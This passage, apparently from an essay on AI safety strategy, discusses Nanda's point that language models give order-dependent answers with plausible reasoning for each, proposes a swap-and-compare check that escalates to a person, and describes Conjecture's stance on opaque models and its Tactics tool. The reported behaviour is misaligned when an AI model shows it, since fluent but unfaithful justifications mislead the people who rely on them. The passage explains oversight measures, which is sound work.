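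Ordinary code can catch some faults in a component's judgement. Nanda told Wiblin that language models comparing two things sometimes gave inconsistent answers when researchers swapped the order, and wrote plausible reasoning for both. If a component had to choose between two suppliers, a program could ask it twice, swapping the order of the names, and refer the decision to a person if the answers differed. This would double the number of model calls, and it would not help if the component chose the wrong supplier both times.

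Conjecture therefore needed opaque networks to be trustworthy enough for narrow jobs with limited consequences. Its position was closer to Nanda's than its criticism of interpretability suggests, since both accepted parts that nobody fully understood and wanted other safeguards around them. Conjecture also still depended on the institutions it criticised. Leahy and Alfour explained that developers who used Tactics could switch between companies' language models. The safety of the developers' programs would therefore still depend partly on how those companies had trained the models.
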